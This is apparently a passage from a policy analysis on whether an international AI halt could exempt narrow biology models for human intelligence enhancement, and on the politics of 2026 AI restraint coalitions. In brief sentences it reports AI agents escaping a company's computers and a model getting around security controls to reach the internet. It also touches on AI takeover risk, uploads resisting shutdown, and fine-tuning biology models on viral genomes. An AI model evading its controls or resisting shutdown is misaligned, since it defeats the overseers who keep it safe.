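AI has helped less with the main obstacle, which is giving an edited cell the right chemical state to become a child. Evo 2's developers designed DNA that cells opened and closed in a chosen pattern, and confirmed the result by experiment. A clinic would instead need to reset the pattern without changing the DNA. Models could suggest which chemicals to try, but scientists have little data on human eggs and embryos to train such models.

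AI might design better virus shells to carry editing tools into adult brains. It might also help identify which genetic variants still affect intelligence after childhood, but nobody has changed those variants in adults and measured the result, so AI has no examples to train on. Adult trials would at least produce results sooner, because a volunteer could take an intelligence test within months. Researchers would still have to monitor volunteers for cancer and immune reactions for years.

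Uploading may need AI most. The scientists who mapped the fruit fly's brain used AI to trace each neuron through microscope images, and then people corrected the errors. Nobody could do this by hand for anything as large as a human brain. An image model trained only on pictures of brain tissue seems an ideal candidate for exemption, but Scher and colleagues mention connectomics, the mapping of brain wiring, among the research that governments might have to restrict if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Governments writing an exemption for biology would have to decide whether that risk matters more than the help AI could give to uploading.

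Even a large speed-up would save little time overall on the germline route. If AI halved the time needed to develop embryo enhancement, the fast timetable would fall from 35 years to 33, and the slow one from 61 to 53.5. If a halt has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, the speed-up would raise its chance of lasting long enough from 49% to 51% in the fast case and from 29% to 34% in the slow one. An exemption would cancel that gain if it raised the yearly risk from 2% to just over 2.1% in the fast case, or to 2.3% in the slow one. Yudkowsky was therefore right to treat the exception as something he could give up.

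The adult route could change that. If AI made an adult method work in ten years, and the enhanced adults needed ten more for their research, the halt would have to last only 20 years, and the chance of that would be 67%. The exemption would then be worth having even if it raised the yearly risk to nearly 3.5%. But Benson-Tilsen doubts that any adult method will work well enough. If the exemption had a one in ten chance of making such a method work, the average gain would be about two percentage points, about the same as for embryos.

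### Whether narrow AI is useful enough

Some people doubt that narrow AI would help medicine much. One participant in an online debate argued that general AI agents would speed up science the most, and that whatever makes them useful also makes them dangerous. The participant expected tools like AlphaFold to do far less for health than agents that could replace human workers. Medical progress also depends on other industries. More spending on medical research in 1925 wouldn't have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because that first required plants that could liquefy helium in bulk.

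An opponent replied that AI's contributions to science had so far come mostly from biological tools that are unlike chatbots. A commenter under *the costs of caution* similarly thought that people could be cautious about language models without delaying medicine, since language models carried most of the risk and biological tools offered most of the benefit. In Center for Humane Technology's *why superintelligence wont cure cancer*, the physician Emilia Javorsky argues that the promise of a cure from superintelligence does not hold up under scrutiny, but that AI could still transform medicine if people built it in the right way.

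The helium example applies to general AI too. An agent as capable as a human scientist would do more for enhancement than a DNA model, but it couldn't make a child grow up faster either. Its biggest advantage would be in the laboratory steps, where it could plan experiments and interpret failures. Leaving general AI out of the exemption would give up some of the time saved in those steps, but including it would allow the AI that the halt is meant to stop.

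### Objections and replies

**Pathogens.** Biological models can help people design diseases as well as treatments. In 2025 researchers used the Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, but somebody could train it further on them. Doing this for the large version with 10,000 viral genomes of 30,000 letters each would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the level at which the draft agreement would require a report.

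Scher and colleagues count biological weapons among the dangers that a halt would reduce, so it would be odd to exempt the models best suited to making them. But they think humanity could probably survive a biological catastrophe, unlike a takeover by misaligned AI. Governments could license new biology models to a few laboratories, keep the parameters secret and make companies that sell DNA check their orders. That would be safer than publishing the models for everyone, as happens now. The danger of biological weapons is a good reason to control how the models are used, which a rule about training data or computing wouldn't do.

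The line between biology-only AI and general AI can blur. A company could call its general AI a medical assistant, and a government eager for cures might believe it. Someone could also connect a DNA model to an existing chatbot. If the chatbot were old enough to be legal, neither model would break Yudkowsky's conditions on its own, but together they would form a system that can talk, plan and draw on extensive genomic data. A supporter of the exemption can reply that the planning would come from a chatbot whose abilities the halt had already frozen. That is reassuring if the halt freezes chatbots at a safe level, but much less so if they can already do AI research when it begins.

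**Weaker enforcement.** One reader of the TIME article thought the exception would make a ban far harder to enforce, and that AI would keep improving in the exempt field in ways people might find harder to understand. In the draft agreement, Scher and colleagues note that with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore fit a data centre with slow cables and know that nobody could train much there. A laboratory building the next Evo 2 would need fast connections among thousands of chips, so inspectors would have to check what it was training. Its engineers would also keep up their skills in training large models.

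Supporters of an exemption reply that few laboratories would need such a site. Inspectors could watch one or two shared centres closely, with help from the auditors the draft already provides for. Biology might also give some unemployed AI researchers legal work, much as the 1994 centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists. These arguments are reasonable for a small programme, but less convincing if every university hospital asks for its own exemption or governments add one for each industry with a good cause.

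Someone who wants better tools for enhancement could propose that governments delay the halt until the enhancement technology is nearly ready. AI would keep improving in the meantime, and general models would do more of the biology. Scientists had no Evo when Yudkowsky wrote his article, and they now have Evo 2. But general AI also improved over that time, to the point where agents escaped from a company's computers.

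Scher and colleagues reply that governments have to stop early, because nobody can foresee when an AI will become dangerous. If they waited, more chips would be in circulation, some governments might have built secret facilities, and inspectors might also have to check how people used finished models.

Suppose governments delayed the halt, and general AI then halved the time needed to develop embryo enhancement. With the same 2% yearly risk, the delay would be worthwhile on the fast timetable only if it added less than about a 4% chance of catastrophe before the halt began. On the slow timetable the limit would be about 14%. Anyone who thinks the present path is as dangerous as Yudkowsky does would expect a delay of even a few years to exceed both limits. Someone who puts the danger at a few per cent might accept the delay, but would have little reason to want a 33-year halt afterwards.

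## Whether one political coalition could support both a halt and enhancement

A halt of 30 years or more would need lasting support from voters and governments, who would also have to allow human enhancement for the plan to work. The movement to restrain AI grew quickly in 2026, but many who joined it also object to engineering human beings, often for the same reasons.

### Who wants to restrain AI, and what they think of enhancement

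In early January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else would be there. The Future of Life Institute had invited progressive activists, Trump supporters and AI safety campaigners, and had deliberately excluded the AI industry. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which retells a report in The Verge, the range of people surprised the attendees, but they soon agreed about safety.

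The Pro-Human AI Declaration came out in March 2026. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that it has 34 principles under five headings, such as keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrated power. Its signatories range from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to the American Federation of Teachers. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of 42 organisations, including PauseAI and the campaign group ControlAI, but not MIRI.

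*2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (The News International, 2026) reports that the declaration's signatories want companies to stop racing to superintelligence until there is a broad scientific consensus and strong public support. None of the declaration's five headings mentions human enhancement. Hardin's press release for the institute, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), describes an emerging "pro-human movement", but that name doesn't settle whether the movement would accept enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares think an enhanced person is still human, while some of the signatories see engineered people as part of what they oppose.

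Pause campaigns come closest to wanting MIRI's halt. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026), the head of ControlAI, told governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The next day, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing but said the situation needed practical solutions.

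The campaigners' arguments sometimes weaken the case for enhancement even when they don't discuss it. Aguirre has cited limits on human bioengineering as evidence that societies can refuse a powerful technology. *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (Greenberg, 2026), a May 2026 interview with MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, lists germline engineering in its programme notes beside nuclear and chemical weapons as a case to learn from. The restraint on germline engineering is a good precedent for a halt, but the enhancement plan would require governments to abandon it.

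**Religious groups.** In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter of Church teaching) about AI that condemns both transhumanism, the project of improving people through technology, and posthumanism, the project of superseding them (Gibraltar Chronicle, *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026). La Nación's *Magnifica Humanitas* illustrates transhumanism with brain chips that raise cognitive ability, and posthumanism with a superintelligence that ends up controlling society. So Leo objects both to the danger Yudkowsky wants to prevent and to the human enhancement he proposes as a way out.

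Leo has some sympathy for the wish behind enhancement. In a passage quoted in Secolo d'Italia's *Tra Babele e Gerusalemme* (2026), he recognises a need for a fuller life, less exposed to frailty and suffering, but says Christ's incarnation opens a different way to it. The Catholic Church also has an older objection to the germline route, because it rejects in vitro fertilisation and the discarding of embryos, whatever trait the parents are choosing.

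In All Israel News' *Prominent transhumanist on Artificial General Intelligence*, the evangelical writer Jacob Leonard Rosenberg calls Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide stop a welcome contrast to the reckless rush of AI companies. But after describing Yudkowsky's hope that enhanced people might upload themselves and build a benevolent superintelligence, he concludes that Yudkowsky's view of reality isn't very different from the companies'. He writes that Christians know human nature is "not meant to be escaped, replaced, or transcended".

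**Conservatives.** At the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley said that Americanism and the "transhumanist revolution" could not coexist. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller told the same conference that the people building AI were mostly secular, globalist transhumanists. Both men used "transhumanist" as an accusation, and it fits Yudkowsky at least as well as it fits the heads of the AI companies. Joe Allen, who wrote a book against transhumanism and covered the subject for Bannon's programme *War Room*, was at the New Orleans meeting.

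The right is divided, however. Malcolm and Simone Collins, who campaign for larger families, have chosen embryos partly by predicted intelligence, and Trump signed an order in 2025 to widen access to in vitro fertilisation. Some conservatives might accept embryo selection as a parent's private choice but still object to a government programme that bred AI researchers.

**Labour and the left.** The unions that signed mostly fear that employers will replace workers with AI. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, calls this the "race to replace". Enhancement isn't an obvious issue for the unions, though they might well object if employers began to prefer enhanced recruits. The campaign group Ekō aims its petition at "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" and wants AI tools that amplify human potential (Ekō, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026).

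Some critics on the left treat AI and enhancement as one project. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a family of ideas, including transhumanism, that they say descends from eugenics. They want researchers to give up AGI and build well-defined, narrow systems instead. They would probably welcome a halt, but they count Yudkowsky's circle among those who caused the problem.

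### How far the politics of 2026 are from a halt

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work could keep up (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November, he wrote that he still thinks stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great and companies can build it safely (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build AI safely. He and MIRI therefore disagree partly about facts, such as whether companies can build AI safely.

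Amodei now wants a law with binding rules for the largest developers. Outside testers could examine each model, and regulators could block training, release or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, but proposes no values for the thresholds. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, and an agency could extend the wait.

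Anthropic has adopted its own, shorter wait of 14 days and has postponed pre-training, the long first phase of building a model, for its next system. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* says the postponement will last at least six weeks, from November to January. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after one of them got around its security controls and reached the internet. But both companies kept releasing frontier models and said they meant to slow down without stopping, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

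| Step | What it would stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and testing of its most capable models | While it did safety and security work |
| Anthropic's delay | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same use, at every frontier company | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency says so |
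| White House accord | Nothing | |
| US–China dialogue | Nothing | |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | The race to superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above a ceiling, and much AI research | No end date |

A 35-year halt would last about 300 times as long as Anthropic's delay. Even the extra year or two that Amodei has called for would end long before anyone born from an edited embryo was old enough to work on alignment. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) argues that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence to set an example on safety, and that this draws its rivals into competing on both superintelligence and safety. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations expects competing incentives to make a slowdown unlikely (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*,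 2026).

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. They say these limits can rise as safety techniques improve "and as human capabilities grow" (OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*). Altman says in an accompanying post that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be (reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

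Altman and Brockman don't say how human capabilities would grow, and they may be thinking of education or AI tools. If enhancement counted, it could work against Yudkowsky's plan, because a limit tied to human ability would automatically rise as people got smarter, letting companies build smarter AI whether or not anybody had solved alignment. OpenAI would measure AI partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is hard to compare with human ability, since people don't have a standard perplexity score.

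The US government is further from a halt than the companies are. Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. He and the heads of six technology companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors that no court can enforce. His talks with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a plan for regular dialogue. These steps fall far short of an agreement on training, but MIRI's halt would have to begin with those two governments, and they now have somewhere to discuss it.

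Congress may act sooner than the president. The Democrats won the November midterm elections decisively and take control in January 2027, which makes safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. If Amodei's proposals became law, an agency could stop a dangerous model, which would give the United States part of the "off switch" that MIRI asks for. But the agency would have no authority over foreign developers, and Amodei intends any stop to be temporary.

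### Who supports enhancement, and where they stand on a halt

Supporters of intelligence enhancement fall into two camps with opposite views of AI. Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen want a halt, and GeneSmith wants the biology ready in case there is one. A grant adviser in the field says that many leaders in AI safety rank enhancement second or third, behind stopping AI and trying to solve alignment. The adviser asked staff at a large philanthropic funder whether they would welcome a grantmaker for enhancement, and got no answer.

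This camp gets some of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the declaration. One of the movement's founders is therefore paying for research that some of the movement's most prominent members regard as an attack on human nature. One donor can support both causes, but a political party would find it much harder to do so.

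The camp that supports enhancement is richer and includes people who are building AI. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had invested in Preventive, a company that studies embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, hoping it would help people keep up with AI. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, then started his own AI company. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expected AI to help parents prevent most mental illness by screening embryos, though he warned that they might also unknowingly select against good traits.

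A few companies, such as Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, already sell parents predictions of their embryos' intelligence. Their business doesn't depend on a halt, and they might lose customers if it caused a recession in the technology industry. Ekō's supporters could reasonably ask why they should trust enhancement if Altman, whom their petition attacks, is paying for research into embryo editing. Yudkowsky would answer that the halt comes first and would stop Altman's main business.

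### Whether the same voters support both

Polls on AI are encouraging for advocates of restraint. InfoCom's *Συμμαχία ηγετών υπογράφει διακήρυξη ζητώντας όρια στην ανάπτυξη της ΤΝ* (2026) reports that American voters preferred human control to faster development by eight to one, and that 69% wanted a ban on superintelligence until it is proven safe. But campaigners published these figures to support a declaration calling for limits on AI development, and a respondent can agree with such a ban without having thought about inspectors, chip limits or a 35-year wait.

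Public opinion on enhancement depends heavily on its purpose. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans thought gene editing was appropriate for treating a serious disease that a baby would have at birth, but only 19% thought so for making a baby more intelligent. In a survey published in *Science* in 2023, 38% said they would probably use embryo selection, if it were free and safe, to improve a child's chances of getting into a top college, compared with 28% for gene editing.

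None of these polls asked the same people about both subjects, so they give only a range for the overlap. If 69% support the ban and 19% accept editing for intelligence, between 0% and 19% support both. If the two opinions are unrelated, the figure is about 13% (69% of 19%).

| View of enhancement | Share who hold it | Fewest who could also back the ban | Most | If the views are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
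| Editing a baby for intelligence is appropriate (2018) | 19% | 0% | 19% | 13% |
| Would probably select an embryo for college chances (2023) | 38% | 7% | 38% | 26% |

On these figures, at least half of all Americans support the ban and reject editing for intelligence, which is at least 72% of the ban's supporters (50 out of 69). Most Americans support the ban, but fewer than half support both policies, even if the two opinions overlap as much as possible.

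The figures are only a rough guide because they come from different years and different kinds of question. Wanting to use embryo selection for one's own child is also different from letting others use it. Nobody asked about enhancing people to prevent human extinction. That might get more support than enhancing them for college, or less, since it would assign the children a task before they were born.

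### The case for putting off the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares's answer to these numbers is that the coalition doesn't have to agree on enhancement. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose that everyone who doesn't want to die should cooperate on shutting down the AI companies, and leave the argument over whether to outlaw or subsidise enhancement until the immediate danger has passed.

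Such a coalition is coherent because the halt would come before the enhancement. People who want unenhanced researchers to use the halt to work on alignment, and people who never want superintelligence built, need the same treaty as Yudkowsky for its first years. Politicians often form alliances on these terms. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union defeated Germany together while disagreeing about what should happen to Europe afterwards, though they fell out almost as soon as they had won.

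The two halves of the plan also need different amounts of agreement. A halt needs nearly every government, because it fails if even one country capable of building frontier AI refuses to join. Enhancement needs only one country that permits it. If Yudkowsky's allies on the halt, such as American conservatives and European bishops, kept embryo editing illegal at home, scientists could do the work somewhere else. Rival governments might be alarmed, because a country raising thousands of unusually intelligent children would look as if it were preparing for something.

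The declaration's condition for lifting a ban is another point in favour of a single coalition. Its signatories ask for scientific consensus and public support but don't specify who should do the science, so a design by enhanced researchers would meet the scientific half of the condition if other scientists came to accept it. Public support would be harder to win, because a public that had never accepted engineered people might not accept a superintelligence designed by such people.

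### How allies could block the rest of the plan

The allies wouldn't need a new law to stop embryo editing in most places. Dozens of countries already forbid pregnancies from edited embryos, and since 2015 Congress has barred American regulators from considering applications to try it. Supporters of editing would have to win a vote to change these laws, and a government that owed its halt to religious conservatives would be unlikely to push for one. Embryo selection remains legal in the United States, but produces a much smaller gain.

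If enhancement stayed illegal everywhere, Yudkowsky and Soares would have a halt but no way they trust to end it. Other supporters of a halt would lose much less, because they rely on ordinary researchers to solve alignment or want the halt to be permanent.

This is a serious objection to the plan as a route to superintelligence, but a weak objection to the halt itself. If Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger is right, even an endless halt is far better than not halting. The allies might also accept some of the other paths he and Soares recommend.

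Opponents of a halt could try to discredit it by linking it to enhancement, saying that transhumanists want to shut down a leading American industry until they have bred a race of geniuses. Yudkowsky and Soares have made this easy with their own phrase, "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses", which Bostrom quoted. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House already dismiss the Future of Life Institute as doomers, and would probably use this argument too.

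Rosenberg's article is one small piece of evidence about how a religious ally reacts. He knew about the uploads and Yudkowsky's statement that he would in principle trade humanity for superintelligences that cared about one another (Yudkowsky added that nobody faces that choice). Rosenberg lost much of his trust in Yudkowsky as a result, but still welcomed the halt. A senator who has to defend a treaty to voters may be less forgiving than a columnist.

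A law against AI could also catch some kinds of enhancement by accident. Uploading is the clearest case, because an uploaded person would be a program running on a computer. The declaration's signatories want to deny AI systems legal personhood and to forbid systems that copy themselves or resist being switched off. Uploaded researchers would have no rights under the first rule and would break the second if they resisted being switched off. Lawmakers who dislike transhumanism might decline to write an exception.

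A law halting AI would restrict implants only if they ran capable AI inside the device. It wouldn't cover gene editing, since an edited child isn't a machine. The risk that the law would block enhancement is therefore small for germline editing and large for the uploading that the MIRI footnote mentions. Legislators could reduce this risk by defining AI as software that developers train, although a hostile court might rule that researchers train uploads too.

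Supporters of a halt also disagree about how much other technology to give up. In the comments on MIRI's strategy update, one person wanted to accept human limits, deliberately let technology stagnate and teach people to be less individualistic. Another replied that a moratorium on AGI could leave room for rapid progress on longevity, space travel and much else. Only the second view can include enhancement, and people who hold the first might want the halt to cover biology from the start.

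### Whether to argue for enhancement now

MIRI says it has chosen candour over diplomacy. Its 2024 communications strategy, written by Duleba, reports that several people advised the institute to be pragmatic, stay within the range of acceptable opinion and save up its credibility. She declined because many other groups were already doing that, audiences can tell when somebody is manipulating them, and a softened message wouldn't bring about the drastic action MIRI wants. MIRI was willing to be discounted or uninvited for a while to build a reputation for honesty.

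MIRI also refuses to bargain down its main demand. Duleba feared that ordinary politics would reduce strong laws to "ineffective compromises", and thought politicians would pass strong enough ones only if they understood that superintelligence would kill their children too. Enhancement isn't the main demand, so there is room for a deal on it. If a government offered a full halt together with a ban on human enhancement, the supplement's reasoning implies that MIRI should accept. MIRI would have reason to ask for regular reviews of the ban, just as its draft agreement comes up for review every three years.

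Hiding the enhancement plan would be dishonest, and impossible anyway after so many interviews, but honesty doesn't require anyone to campaign for it. MIRI has so far compromised by arguing publicly for the halt and mentioning enhancement in a footnote or an online supplement. That is honest, but an unfriendly reader who discovers the footnote may think it was meant to stay unnoticed. A sentence in the main text saying what Yudkowsky and Soares hope for, and that their allies needn't share the hope, would remove the suspicion with little downside.

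The reason to argue for enhancement openly now is that it would take decades. If governments agreed to a halt but spent ten years disputing enhancement before the biological work started, the fast timetable would grow from 35 years to 45. If the halt had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting long enough would fall from 49% to 40%.

Much of the early biology, however, is the same for preventing disease as for raising intelligence, including accurate edits, eggs made from stem cells and long safety trials. Most Americans in Pew's survey approved of editing to treat disease. Advocates could support that work without mentioning intelligence, but this would resemble the behaviour Duleba complained of at other organisations, where staff agree with MIRI in private and say something milder in public. The honest approach would be to support the medical research for its own sake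 and, when asked, admit that they also hope it will help raise intelligence.

There is some evidence that blunt writing about AI is effective. Yudkowsky's 2023 article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and a group that tested its effect on readers thought the results were good, though others found its tone unprofessional. But the article was about the halt and contained almost nothing on enhancement, so it doesn't show how the public would react to that part of the plan. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing one group of voters the case for a halt, showing another the same text with an added paragraph on enhanced researchers, and comparing their support.

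The more someone thinks enhanced researchers are needed, the more support they can accept losing by campaigning openly for enhancement. Suppose a campaign that keeps quiet about enhancement has a 20% chance of winning a halt, and that enhancement then goes ahead in 40% of cases. An open campaign would raise the 40% to 60%, but might make a halt less likely. The person described earlier gives unenhanced researchers a 50% chance of solving alignment in a long halt, and adds another 30 percentage points if enhanced ones take part. For that person, an open campaign is worthwhile only if the chance of a halt stays above about 18%. For someone closer to Yudkowsky, who puts those figures at 5% and 45%, the chance could fall to about 14%.
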